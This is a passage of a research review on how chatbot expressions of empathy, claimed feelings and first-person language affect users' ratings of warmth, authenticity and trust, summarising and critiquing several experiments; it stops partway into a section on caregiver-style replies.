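Kadambi and colleagues ran two parallel experiments. They randomly assigned 58 people to a chatbot that varied in warmth and competence, and 57 to one that varied in affective and cognitive empathy. Each quality had three levels, which gave nine combinations per chatbot. Everyone had two exchanges with each combination, 18 in all, and rated each combination on seven-point scales. The chatbots ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 and were limited to eight sentences per reply. Each person discussed either biology, nineteenth-century American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships.

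The table shows how many points the average rating rose between the minimal and maximal level of each quality.

| Rating | Affective empathy | Cognitive empathy | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 0.49 | 0.37 | 1.31 | No detectable change |
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Trust | No detectable change | 0.50 | 0.60 | 2.31 |
| Usefulness | No detectable change | 0.87 | 0.53 | 3.02 |

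Usefulness followed the same pattern as trust, rising with cognitive empathy but not with affective empathy.

Nearly all the gains came between the minimal and medium levels of warmth. Raising warmth from medium to maximal added only 0.06 points of trust, which could easily be chance, and did not make the chatbot's answers seem more useful.

The published instructions don't show what the minimal levels removed. The appendix includes the text that all the levels shared, with a definition of each quality and an instruction to use it in conversation, but not the wording that separated minimal from medium. A chatbot with minimal cognitive empathy might have left out sentences such as "it makes sense that you're worried." It might also have given answers that missed what the person wanted to know, which would be a much more serious fault.

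Participants' other ratings suggest that the answers themselves changed. Raising cognitive empathy from minimal to maximal increased the rating for taking the user's perspective by only 0.31 points, but increased perceived competence by 0.80. This may be because the shared instructions describe cognitive empathy as understanding another person's perspective "to achieve their goals," so a model that followed them would try to give more useful answers.

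A rough calculation shows that perceived competence could account for the whole effect of cognitive empathy on trust. In the other experiment, the competence setting raised perceived competence by 2.97 points and trust by 2.31, or about 0.78 points of trust per point of perceived competence. At that rate, the 0.80-point rise in perceived competence from cognitive empathy would raise trust by about 0.62 points, compared with the actual rise of 0.50. This isn't proof, because the calculation assumes that perceived competence affected trust equally in two groups of people. But the rise in trust may have come more from answers that fit the question than from sentences that express understanding.

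The affective setting did not raise trust, although people noticed it. They rated the chatbot 0.90 points higher on sharing their feelings and 1.31 points higher on warmth. They also rated it 0.46 points higher on taking their perspective, a larger increase than the cognitive setting produced. People apparently took expressions of feeling as a sign of understanding. Removing those expressions might therefore make a model seem less understanding, even if it described the user's situation just as accurately.

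In this experiment, a friendly tone raised trust, but claims of shared feeling had no measurable effect on it. The increase is partly a matter of definition, because the instructions listed trustworthiness as part of warmth, along with friendliness, kindness and sincerity. Still, a fully flat style would remove the friendly tone that raised trust, as well as the claims of feeling.

### The sentences behind the labels

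An older experiment seems to show the opposite. In *Should Machines Express Sympathy and Empathy?*, Liu and Sundar (2018) tested a chatbot that gave medical information about a sensitive personal issue. In one study, 158 people read a user's conversation with the chatbot, and in another, 88 people talked to it themselves. People preferred expressions of sympathy and empathy to advice alone.

Penn State's account of the research, *Empathetic machines favored by skeptics but might creep out believers*, gives examples of what each version might say. The last column of the table lists what each sentence implies about the chatbot.

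| Version | Example | What it claims about the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | "I am sorry to hear that" | A feeling, though people often say this out of politeness |
| Affective empathy | "I understand your anxiety about the situation" | Understanding |
| Cognitive empathy | "That issue can be quite disturbing" | Nothing |
| Advice only | No added sentence | Nothing |

Sympathy and affective empathy worked best. Sundar said that cognitive empathy "did not quite work" and described it as "almost antiseptic."

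But in the sentence that represented affective empathy, the chatbot says that it understands the user's anxiety, not that it shares it. Most researchers would call that cognitive empathy. The sentence that represented cognitive empathy doesn't mention the user at all. The comparison therefore suggests that people prefer a sentence about their own anxiety to a general remark about their problem, but it doesn't show that they want the chatbot to be anxious too. On this reading, the results are compatible with those of Kadambi and colleagues.

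Confusion of this kind is common in research on empathy. Davis and coauthors argue that the word "empathy" has become too broad to be useful, according to the Association for Psychological Science. One problem they identify is the "jingle fallacy," the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name.

"I am sorry to hear that" is the only example that claims a feeling, and it did well. Liu's explanation is that most participants didn't believe machines could have emotions, so they took the phrase as a courtesy. Participants who thought machines might have emotions reacted negatively to both sympathy and empathy. If Liu is right, this weakens the complaint that conventional phrases like this one deceive users. The same reasoning wouldn't justify "my heart aches for you," which is harder to read as politeness.

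These findings come from small groups. If the 88 people who used the chatbot were split evenly, only about 22 tried each version, too few to tell whether expressing sympathy worked better than saying "I understand your anxiety."

In a newer experiment, *Cognitive vs. emotional empathy* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), people were more satisfied with a health-assistant chatbot that expressed emotional empathy than with one that expressed cognitive empathy, and more willing to use it. Part of the effect came from social presence, the sense of being with someone, which fits the finding that affective empathy makes a chatbot seem closer and more human. But being satisfied with a chatbot and willing to use it is not the same as trusting its advice.

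### A reaction displayed beside the reply

Most of these comparisons replace one kind of empathy with another. A more useful question for developers is whether a claim of feeling adds anything to a reply that already shows understanding. *Using a Secondary Channel to Display the Internal Empathic Resonance* (Schmidmaier, Rupp and Mayer, 2025) came close to testing this.

In one study, researchers asked 188 people to spend five to ten minutes telling a chatbot about a difficult situation with another person, such as a disagreement. For every message, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote a reply of two or three sentences that reflected and validated what the person had said, and an "inner thought" of at most six words, such as "That makes me sad." Everyone saw the replies, but only half the participants saw the thoughts, which appeared in a separate field about a second before each reply.

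People who saw the thoughts gave the chatbot a median score of 74.0 out of 100 for perceived empathy, compared with 64.5 among those who didn't, but the two groups' scores overlapped heavily. The reported test statistic implies that a randomly chosen person who saw the thoughts had about a 60 percent chance of giving a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. The thoughts had no detectable effect on the number or length of the messages people sent.

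Even this modest gain probably overstates the value of claiming feelings, because most of the thoughts didn't claim any. The researchers used AI to sort all 2,195 thoughts and found that most expressed understanding or validation, as in "Longing for connection is painful." Some were ambiguous, such as "Feeling their confusion and curiosity," which could describe the user's state or the machine's. Others did claim a feeling, such as "That makes me feel frustrated," but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the rest.

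The questionnaire, the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale, also favored displays of emotion, because it includes an item on whether the chatbot "expressed emotions." A chatbot that displays "That makes me sad" will score higher on that item almost by definition. Scores on the scale's understanding and trust section also rose, from 67.1 to 73.8, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

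The experiment also did not include a group that saw unemotional text in the extra field, so some of the gain might have come from any sign that the chatbot was paying attention. Schmidmaier and colleagues recommend that such displays avoid claiming actual emotional states.

Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, did include a comparison with unemotional text. Each of their 234 participants told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had stirred up a difficult feeling. Two of the three groups saw a panel of "thinking" for five seconds before the advice arrived. The researchers had GPT-4o write the panel's text as a statement of the chatbot's values and intentions, not a record of how the model had reached its answer. The text emphasized emotional support for one group and expertise for the other. The third group saw no thinking. The same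 prompt produced plain, practical advice for all three groups.

On the emotional responsiveness part of the empathy scale, the chatbot averaged 49.1 out of 100 with emotional thinking, 39.2 with expert thinking and 35.2 with none. The emotional version scored significantly higher than both others, so the extra text and the pause can't explain the whole effect. A typical emotional statement began, "I aim to provide the user with a safe and supportive environment," which expresses an intention rather than a feeling. People rated the chatbot as more emotionally responsive after reading such statements, although the advice that followed was no warmer.

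Expert thinking scored highest for understanding and trust, at 71.6, compared with 61.7 for no thinking. The emotional version averaged 65.4, which did not differ reliably from either. The expert version promised "evidence-based strategies," but its advice came from the same prompt as the advice in the other versions. An unemotional style can therefore also increase trust without any improvement in the advice.

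The emotional display also had drawbacks. Some participants felt let down when plain advice followed a promise of empathy. Some thought a problem with a habit didn't call for so much support, and a few called the display patronizing or fake. Neither kind of thinking significantly changed how much people wanted to use the chatbot again.

### When the user is angry

People in sensitive conversations may be angry, and some evidence suggests that empathetic wording works less well on angry people. In *The Impact of Empathy in Conversational AI*, Brunswicker, Rashidian and colleagues (2024) asked 277 people from Chicago to imagine being tenants in a dispute over a security deposit. The participants got help from an empathetic chatbot, an unempathetic chatbot or a page of frequently asked questions. Both chatbots followed the same legal reasoning and differed only in their wording. About half the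 participants read a version of the story designed to make them angry, in which they had no heating in a Chicago winter and the landlord didn't respond.

People who read the calm version gave the unempathetic chatbot an average trust score of 15.6 and the empathetic one 17.6. People who read the angry version gave them 15.7 and 15.2, and gave their highest score, 16.8, to the page of frequently asked questions. The effect of empathetic wording differed between the two groups by a statistically significant amount.

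The effect on helpfulness is less clear. On average, the chatbot seemed more helpful with empathetic wording, whether or not people were angry, but the main analysis found no significant difference. A separate regression did find one, but it disappeared when the researchers allowed the effect of the wording to depend on anger. They still conclude that empathetic wording made the chatbot seem more helpful to both angry and non-angry people.

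It is also hard to tell which words mattered, because the two chatbots differed in several ways. The empathetic chatbot told users "We truly care about you" and was designed to ask how they felt. It also thanked them for information, invited them to think the problem through together, and said "your landlord" and "you" where the unempathetic chatbot said "the landlord" and "the tenant." The unempathetic chatbot's replies were therefore stiffer than ordinary neutral ones. The calm participants may have liked being addressed directly, and the angry ones may have objected to the claim of caring, but the experiment can't confirm either explanation.

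The paper's text and table also differ on which groups used the empathetic chatbot and which read the angry version, so the direction of these effects needs confirmation.

Research on customer service gives some support to the idea that empathy can backfire. *When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse* (University of South Florida, 2026) describes three experiments by Dezhi Yin and coauthors, which found that empathetic replies from a chatbot could worsen customers' reactions after a company had let them down, because the replies felt intrusive and undermined trust. But in customer service, the chatbot speaks for the company that caused the problem. Someone who is furious with a hospital and complains to ChatGPT is more like the tenant who is angry with a landlord.

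### Scripts, topics and small samples

The age of the chatbots studied may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Liu and Sundar's chatbot gave programmed statements such as "That issue can be quite disturbing", which would fit almost any problem. A language model can refer to details the user has mentioned, such as a biopsy on Tuesday, the wait until Monday and a sleepless night in between. Because it can show understanding more specifically, adding an expression of sympathy may make less difference.

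Experiments that use language models are also harder to control than those that add one scripted sentence, where the researcher knows exactly what changed. Instructing a model to show more cognitive empathy may improve its advice too, as the competence ratings in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment suggest.

Conclusions about trust can also depend on what is being compared. In *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses* (2026), 80 people rated medical chatbots that either did or did not respond empathetically. They trusted the empathetic ones more, whether the chatbot looked barely or highly human-like, and the gain was larger when it looked more human. This result is compatible with the finding that affective empathy doesn't affect trust, because the experiment compared empathy with no empathy, and the gain could have come entirely from showing understanding.

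Two of the experiments partly test whether claims of feeling matter more when the subject is painful, an effect that would not show up in studies of ordinary topics. Schmidmaier and colleagues found that people who described their topic as emotionally challenging gave higher empathy scores in general, with a median of 72.4 compared with 62.5 for everyone else. But displaying the inner thoughts made about the same difference in both groups. Cox and colleagues found no sign that the effect of the thinking panel depended on whether people discussed a habit or a feeling.

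Kadambi and colleagues write that personal topics amplified the effects of their settings, but the topic results they present mostly compare overall ratings. In the empathy experiment, people rated the chatbot as more human-like when they discussed lifestyle or relationships than when they discussed biology or history (3.92 compared with 3.24), but they did not trust it more. This difference between topics does not show that affective empathy mattered more for personal ones.

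None of these checks involved people in a serious crisis. Schmidmaier and colleagues excluded people with an uncontrolled mental health condition that significantly affected their daily lives. Kadambi and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a psychiatric or neurological disorder, and their participants were 21 on average.

The experiment detected no effect of affective empathy on trust, but there may still have been one. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how large it could have been. The test for an effect produced a chi-square statistic of 1.09. Its square root, about 1.04, is the largest number of standard errors by which any two levels of affective empathy could have differed. A standard error was about 0.11 points, so the largest difference in the data was about 0.12. Adding two standard errors for uncertainty gives an upper limit of roughly a third of a point on the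 seven-point scale. The true limit is probably somewhat higher, because the analysis assumed that everyone responded to the settings to the same degree.

A large effect on trust is therefore unlikely for the average participant. But only nine of the 57 people in the experiment on empathy discussed relationships, the topic closest to a sensitive conversation. For those nine alone, the standard error would be about two and a half times as large, or roughly 0.29 points. An effect of half a point, the size of cognitive empathy's effect on trust, could easily go undetected.

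## Do a machine's claims of feeling ring false?

People often find a chatbot's claims of feeling insincere, but there is little sign that this lowers their overall trust in it. Most people doubt that a machine can feel, so they may read "I feel sorry for you" as pretense. Trust may stay the same because such a claim makes the chatbot seem kinder as well as less honest.

In a pilot survey of 199 employed Americans, Raveendhran and Foulk (*Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, 2026) found that people expected AI to have less capacity for empathy than humans. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (*How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors*, 2026) interviewed 21 American chatbot users, all of whom had at some point found a chatbot empathetic. Most of them thought human empathy requires sharing a person's feelings and caring about them, but that AI does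 neither. They still valued the chatbots' understanding and help. People can therefore find a reply useful without believing that the chatbot feels anything for them, but a claim to feel might still put them off.

### Four chatbots and a chest pain

The most direct test is in *Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots* (Seitz, 2024). In Study 1, 355 people imagined having chest pain that spread to their arms and got worse when they breathed or moved. Seitz chose these symptoms because they suggest heart trouble but often come from harmless muscle tension. Each person then answered questions from one of four chatbots, mostly by pressing buttons.

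All four chatbots followed the same script and gave the same assessment, that seven of ten such patients have muscle tension, two of ten have a spinal problem, and fewer than one in ten are having a heart attack. Three of them also added three or four short messages meant to convey a particular kind of empathy. The table gives an example of each, with average ratings on seven-point scales.

| Chatbot | Example message | What it claims about the chatbot | Warmth | Authenticity |
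|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling with the user | "I can well understand your concerns" | Understanding | 4.91 | 4.42 |
| Feeling for the user | "I feel sorry for you" | A feeling | 4.94 | 4.55 |
| Offering help | "I will give my best to help you" | An intention | 4.78 | 4.90 |
| No empathy | No added message | Nothing | 4.22 | 5.45 |

Perceived authenticity is how much a chatbot seems to be what it presents itself as. Seitz measured it with five statements, including that the chatbot's messages "seemed put-on" and that it was play-acting to please patients. People who disagreed with such statements gave the chatbot a high authenticity score.

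All three kinds of empathy made the chatbot seem warmer and less authentic. Offering help added nearly as much warmth as the other two kinds but reduced authenticity only about half as much. Seitz had expected it not to reduce authenticity at all, because a chatbot that offers practical help doesn't claim to feel or understand anything, which fits better with how people think of computers.

The "feeling with" chatbot has a misleading name, as does the "affective empathy" version in Liu and Sundar's experiment. The "feeling with" chatbot said it understood the user, not that it shared the user's fear, and its messages scored lowest for authenticity. People apparently doubted a scripted program's claim to understand them at least as much as its claim to feel sorry for them. If people react the same way to newer chatbots, a developer who deleted "I feel sorry for you" but kept "I understand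 your concerns" would keep much of what sounds fake.

However, the script produced "I can well understand your concerns" whatever the user had entered. Seitz suggests that such messages might seem more genuine if a chatbot sent them only after correctly recognizing how the user felt. None of the four chatbots validated the user's fear with a phrase that didn't refer to the chatbot itself, such as "it makes sense that you're worried," so the experiment can't show whether that would sound fake too.

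### How warmth and authenticity cancel out

Seitz also asked people whether they would use the chatbot again, and used mediation analysis to trace how the added messages might have affected their answers. This method splits an effect into routes through other measurements. One route runs from the messages to warmth, then to trust, then to intended use. The other runs through authenticity instead of warmth. Each step has a coefficient, the number of points the next rating changes when the previous one rises by a point. Multiplying the coefficients along a route gives its estimated effect.

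The "feeling with" messages raised warmth by 0.68 points. Each extra point of warmth was associated with 0.36 points more trust, and each extra point of trust with 0.87 points more intended use. The messages' effect on intended use through warmth is therefore about +0.21 points (0.68 × 0.36 × 0.87). The same messages lowered authenticity by 1.02 points, and each extra point of authenticity was associated with 0.28 points more trust, so the effect through authenticity is about −0.25 points (−1.02 × 0.28 × 0.87).

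| Chatbot | Warmth route | Authenticity route | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling with the user | 0.68 × 0.36 × 0.87 = +0.21 | −1.02 × 0.28 × 0.87 = −0.25 | −0.04 |
| Feeling for the user | 0.71 × 0.36 × 0.87 = +0.22 | −0.90 × 0.28 × 0.87 = −0.22 | 0.00 |
| Offering help | 0.56 × 0.36 × 0.87 = +0.18 | −0.54 × 0.28 × 0.87 = −0.13 | +0.04 |

(The sums use unrounded products. Seitz's model also has smaller routes that bypass trust, and these largely cancel too.)

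Leaving out the last factor gives predicted effects on trust itself of −0.04, 0.00 and +0.05 points for the three chatbots. With about 90 people per chatbot, Seitz could not have detected differences that small, and the four chatbots did not differ significantly in trust or intended use. On these figures, deleting "I feel sorry for you" would lower trust by reducing warmth about as much as it would raise trust by increasing authenticity.

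The calculation depends on a causal claim that the experiment didn't test. Seitz assigned people to chatbots at random, so differences in the warmth and authenticity ratings came from the messages or from chance. But how authentic each person found their chatbot wasn't randomly assigned. Someone who already liked the idea of health chatbots might have rated theirs as warm, authentic and trustworthy, so the three ratings could rise together even if none of them affected the others.

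There is some evidence that this happened. When Seitz controlled for people's general attitude to health chatbots and for how dangerous they thought the symptoms were, the coefficient linking warmth to trust fell from 0.36 to 0.22, and the one linking authenticity to trust fell from 0.28 to 0.17. Controlling for other attitudes might have reduced them further. The questionnaires also overlap, since one authenticity item is about whether the chatbot's style was credible and one trust item is about whether it seemed trustworthy.

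### A human face and a human physician

Claims of feeling still lowered a chatbot's authenticity when it looked more human. In Study 2, Seitz gave the chatbots the name Jan and a photograph of a male physician, and 345 new participants went through the same scenario. "Feeling with" messages lowered authenticity by 0.78 points and "feeling for" messages by 0.75. Offers of help no longer lowered it detectably (0.15 points), though they still added 0.46 points of warmth. These offers used "I" as often as the other messages, so the word alone probably wasn't what sounded fake.

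The name and face also seem to have made the chatbots come across as less authentic. Authenticity averaged 4.54 across all four versions, compared with 4.82 in Study 1, while warmth rose from 4.72 to 4.90. Because Seitz recruited the two groups separately, other differences between them may have contributed. As in Study 1, the four chatbots did not differ significantly in trust or intended use.

Study 3 tested whether such phrases also seem inauthentic when they come from a human. In it, 361 people watched a seven-minute video of a text chat between a patient and what they believed was a human physician, who sent nearly the same messages as Jan. None of the messages significantly changed how authentic the physician seemed. The "feeling with" messages raised the physician's authenticity rating by 0.12 points, whereas they lowered Jan's by 0.78. The difference between these effects is about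 three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But people talked to Jan themselves and only watched the physician's chat, which may explain part of the difference.

Study 3 also raises a problem for the idea that lost authenticity kept empathy from increasing trust. The physician's empathetic messages added warmth without reducing authenticity, so trust should have risen. Multiplying the study's coefficients predicts a rise of 0.2 to 0.3 points. Yet the four groups' trust ratings were so similar that chance alone would produce larger differences about nine times in ten. Either something else offset the warmth, or warmth increases trust less than the correlations suggest. Either explanation could also apply to the chatbots in the first two studies.

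No published study appears to have repeated Seitz's experiment with a language model, and there are reasons to expect different results. A language model's more specific replies might make a claim of understanding more believable. Seitz also points out that people may get used to emotional machines, or may learn more about how the machines work and find the emotion less convincing. In Cox and colleagues' experiment with displayed "thinking", some participants called a language model's promises of support fake, which suggests that people still have this complaint about the newer technology.

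### The same words under a different label

Another way to study disbelief is to keep the words the same and change what people are told about their source. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies that did this with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional experience of their own and received a reply written by an AI. Some were told that it came from an AI, and others that it came from a person.

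People found a reply more empathetic and supportive when they believed a person, rather than an AI, had written it, and it left them with more positive and fewer negative emotions. The effect appeared with short and long replies, different delays and different language models. Among people who thought a human had replied, those who suspected that the human had used AI gave lower ratings.

The kind of empathy mattered too. In one set of studies, an AI wrote replies that emphasized understanding, shared feeling or concern for the person's welfare. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, people rated the understanding replies almost the same whether they were labeled as written by an AI or a human, while the other two kinds seemed more empathetic when people thought a human had written them. This fits the authenticity objection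 well, because readers can see understanding in the text but have to trust that shared feeling and concern are real.

Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the basic experiment as a class project, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a final sample of 272 people. The gap between the labels was 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original. It was significant for shared feeling and concern but not for understanding, although Zhao doesn't report testing whether these gaps differed from one another.

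These replies lose some of their value when labeled as AI, but not all of it. The headline of Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human* overstates the effect, because people rated the replies as empathetic under both labels. In Zhao's main test, replies averaged about 8.5 out of 10 for empathy when labeled as AI and about 9.2 when labeled as human.

An AI's better wording may make up for what its reply loses when people know an AI wrote it. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) separated a message's actual source from the source people believed it had. AI-written messages made recipients feel more heard than human-written ones did, but learning that a message came from an AI made them feel less heard. When both labels were accurate, the two effects roughly offset each other, and people felt equally heard by AI and humans, according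 to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025). In the 2025 paper's own four experiments, 556 people judged replies to other people's experiences. They rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones, even when they knew which was which. But people judging a reply to a stranger may care less about who wrote it than the stranger would.

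Not every experiment finds a penalty. In the first experiment in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, 641 people read relationship advice labeled as human-written, AI-written or neither, regardless of its actual source. The labels made no significant difference to any rating. They may have been easy to miss, since almost a third of the people originally recruited couldn't recall what they had been told.

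In a second experiment, with 500 people, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added an icon. This time, the AI label lowered ratings of emotional empathy from 3.41 to 3.08 out of 5 and ratings of overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60. The effects on understanding and on wanting to help were smaller and did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance. People who saw the AI label therefore discounted shared feeling more than understanding, as in the experiments by Rubin and colleagues, but they also rated the advice lower overall.

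### Talking to something that says it cares

Most of these experiments involved a single reply, but *The Illusion of Empathy* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 155 live text conversations in which crowdworkers discussed a news article with another person or with a chatbot. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and were instructed to act like a highly empathetic person and not like an AI. However, the word "Bot" appeared before each of their messages, so participants could tell they were chatbots.

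People rated the chatbots' empathy at 4.04 out of 7 and their human partners' at 5.42. On separate scales from 0 to 4, the chatbots scored 0.75 points lower than the human partners on sharing the user's emotions but only 0.33 lower on seeing the user's point of view. Yet people rated conversations with chatbots higher in overall quality and felt equally close to both kinds of partner.

The wording of the main question, whether the partner had "genuine empathy," probably widened the gap. Someone who believes machines can't feel could like everything the chatbot wrote and still answer no. The chatbot users could also all see that they were talking to a bot, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of knowing this from the effect of what the chatbot wrote.

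GPT-4o also rated the chatbots as less empathetic, even though the researchers did not tell it which speakers were chatbots. This suggests that the text itself contributed to the lower ratings. But the evidence is weak, because GPT-4o's ratings barely matched the users' and it could identify the chatbots somewhat better than chance.

A lack of emotional language doesn't seem to explain the chatbots' lower scores. An automatic classifier detected more emotional reactions in the chatbots' messages than in the humans'. Chatbots with more emotional reactions also tended to receive slightly higher empathy ratings, with a correlation of 0.19. A correlation that small could easily be chance, but it doesn't suggest that cutting emotional reactions would have raised the ratings.

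Averages like these can also hide strong disagreement. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2026), 100 employees of a technology company discussed a stressful situation at work with a GPT-4o chatbot, which asked them 11 questions designed to help them see the situation differently. Their average stress about it fell from 3.38 to 3.09 out of 5, but without a control group, the researchers can't say how much of this was due to the chatbot.

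Some participants complained about the chatbot's tone. One wrote, "The whole mimicking empathy is annoying," and another felt it was "trying too hard." Others liked this tone. One person called a message "kind" despite knowing it was automated, and another said the bot "still felt like it was trying to be understanding." The researchers had not asked about empathy, so the comments don't show how common either view was.

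A flat style would remove the mimicry that annoyed the first participant, but it would not satisfy two others who objected to talking to a machine at all. One disliked "the fact that it was not a real person," and the other said they did not trust software that can't feel emotions.

### Would dropping the claims recover the lost value?

The experiments with labels don't show that a developer could improve an AI's replies by keeping the understanding and dropping the shared feeling. Even if people heavily discount shared feeling from an AI and don't discount understanding, replies that express only understanding wouldn't necessarily do better.

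Chatbot users normally know that they are talking to a machine, so the relevant comparison for a developer is between two replies that both carry the AI label. Suppose people rate a reply that claims shared feeling at 9 when they think a human wrote it and at 8 when they think an AI did, while they rate a reply that only shows understanding at 8 either way. The AI label lowers the emotional reply's rating by a point, but replacing that reply with the one that only shows understanding would not raise the rating.

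Seitz made that kind of comparison and found that, without the claims, the chatbot seemed more authentic but less warm, with no detectable difference in trust. Schmidmaier and colleagues, whose participants also knew they were talking to a chatbot, found that displaying its "inner thoughts" slightly raised perceived empathy, though few of those thoughts claimed a feeling. Neither result suggests that removing claims of feeling would make people rate a chatbot as highly as a human when they know it is a chatbot.

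People also discount what a machine says on matters unrelated to feeling. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) asked 1,050 people to rate medical advice attributed to a human, an AI or both. Advice attributed to an AI scored 0.27 standard deviations lower for empathy and 0.28 lower for reliability than advice attributed to a human. Advice attributed to both fared no better than advice attributed to an AI alone. If people also consider a machine's facts less reliable, removing phrases like "I'm sorry" won't change that.

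Part of what people want from a human is to know that a person has read their message, which an AI can't provide by changing its style. When Rubin and colleagues let people choose between an immediate AI reply and a slower human one, many waited for the human. Some even chose to wait for a person to read about their experience without replying. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) also found that people's choices went against their ratings.

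People's doubts about machines can also work in a chatbot's favor. In six studies with 3,341 people, Raveendhran and Foulk examined support after minor slights, such as a rude remark. People worried less about being judged when the support came from an AI, or when they believed it did, and this was associated with better well-being immediately afterward. They also expected little empathy from an AI, so its replies exceeded their expectations more than a human's did, which led them to consider the support more effective.

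These two benefits have opposite implications for a flat style. If people relax because they believe a machine has no feelings about them, a chatbot that says its heart aches could make them self-conscious again. But a chatbot that showed no empathy would lose the advantage of being kinder than people expected. Raveendhran and Foulk compared AI with human support but did not test different styles of AI reply, so it is unknown whether a chatbot that shows understanding without claiming to feel anything would keep both benefits.

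## What changes when a model stops saying "I" or describing its own experience?

Replacing "I" with an impersonal phrase barely changes how people rate a chatbot's answers. Describing invented experiences has larger effects. A chatbot that talks about its own troubles can encourage people to open up, but the troubles are fictional, and some people find this unsettling. Developers can therefore decide separately whether a chatbot says "I" and whether it describes invented experiences.

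### "I found" and "the system found"

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 American adults ask a simulated language model 20 set questions, four each about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking. Each answer began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found", and the rest of the answer was the same. About half the participants only read the answers, while the others also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud.

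Using "I" made no detectable difference to how human the system seemed or how trustworthy people found it overall. The published statistics suggest that any effect on human-likeness is unlikely to exceed about three-quarters of a point on a scale from 5 to 25. The voice, by contrast, made the system seem more human and its answers seem more accurate.

According to the paper's abstract, "I" increased trust only for answers about medications. People rated those answers as more accurate and less risky to rely on when they began with "I." But the full results also show the opposite for career advice, where people rated answers with "I" as less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" made the system sound like an expert on drugs but made its career advice sound subjective.

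All four shifts were tiny, with coefficients of 0.04 or 0.05 on a log-odds scale. Under the usual coding for this kind of analysis, "I" counts as +1 and "the system" as −1, so the gap between them is twice the coefficient, or about 0.1. If someone had a 50 percent chance of giving one of the higher accuracy ratings to an answer about medications that began with "the system," beginning it with "I" instead would raise that chance to about 52.5 percent.

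The two shifts in accuracy ratings are also less certain than the paper suggests. It reports standard errors of about 0.004 for them, but 0.02 for health questions in the same analysis and for all the corresponding effects on risk. Every area had four questions, so a fivefold difference in precision is implausible. With a standard error of 0.02, the medication effect would still be fairly clear, but the career effect would be borderline.

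These results don't transfer easily to sensitive conversations. The participants asked about things like the dosage of an antibiotic, and they may have stopped reading an opening they saw 20 times. "The system found" also refers to the program itself, so the experiment compared two kinds of self-reference and did not test an answer that went straight to the dosage.

A follow-up with 1,530 adults makes it less likely that the average hides a strong reaction in one age group. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared four generations, the youngest aged 18 to 26 and the oldest 58 to 78. The youngest group trusted the system least and found it least human-like. But using "I" again had no general effect, and the generations did not differ in how they responded to the pronoun or the voice.

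### Pronouns throughout a conversation

The pronoun might matter more if it appeared throughout a conversation and not just in a stock opening. In *It seemed like an annoying woman*, Vanderlyn, Weber and colleagues (2021) had 127 American crowdworkers imagine being students and ask a chatbot about registering for exams. Three versions of the chatbot gave the same information. The warm version said "I" often and apologized for bad news. The matter-of-fact version said "I" half as often and tended to scold ("You have to pay attention to registration deadlines!"). The impersonal version used neither "I" nor "you" and relied on passive sentences.

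The table shows how far the first two versions scored above or below the impersonal one on five-point scales. Asterisks mark differences that met the researchers' strict significance threshold.

| Rating | Warm version | Matter-of-fact version |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | +0.94* | +0.77* |
| Likability | +0.74* | +0.08 |
| Acceptance of the language style | +0.49* | −0.05 |
| Acceptance of how the chatbot used or avoided "I" | +0.47 | +0.01 |
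| Satisfaction with completing the task | +0.45 | +0.17 |

People did not find the matter-of-fact version, which said "I", more likable than the impersonal one. This suggests that "I" alone doesn't make a chatbot likable, although the matter-of-fact version's scolding may have canceled out a benefit. People reported a better balance of positive and negative feelings after using the warm version than after using the impersonal one, but the difference, 6 points on a scale from −24 to 24, narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance.

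In their comments, people gave the pronoun more credit. Thirteen users of the warm version said "I" made it seem human, compared with two users of the matter-of-fact version. In a pilot with 12 students who tried all three versions, ten said the frequent "I" made the warm one more realistic. They may have been right, but the warm version also contained the apologies and sympathy, so its users could not experience the pronoun separately. Many other people noticed nothing unusual about the pronouns, and comments on the impersonal version, which had none, were broadly similar.

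"You" may be more valuable than "I." Twenty-five people described the chatbot's use of "you" as natural, while only five said this about its absence. Two of the three versions used "you," so the second number would have been about 12 if people had liked both equally. One participant wrote, "Using you made me feel like it cared." A developer who avoids "I" by writing in the passive can easily lose "you" as well. A sentence like "Call the clinic tomorrow and ask whether someone will phone you" avoids "I" but keeps "you."

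### "I've been there too"

In online groups for people caring for a relative with dementia, members often answer questions by describing what happened in their own family. Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, studied how language models respond when told to answer like a fellow caregiver. They had three fairly small models reply to more than 11,000 posts from two such groups.

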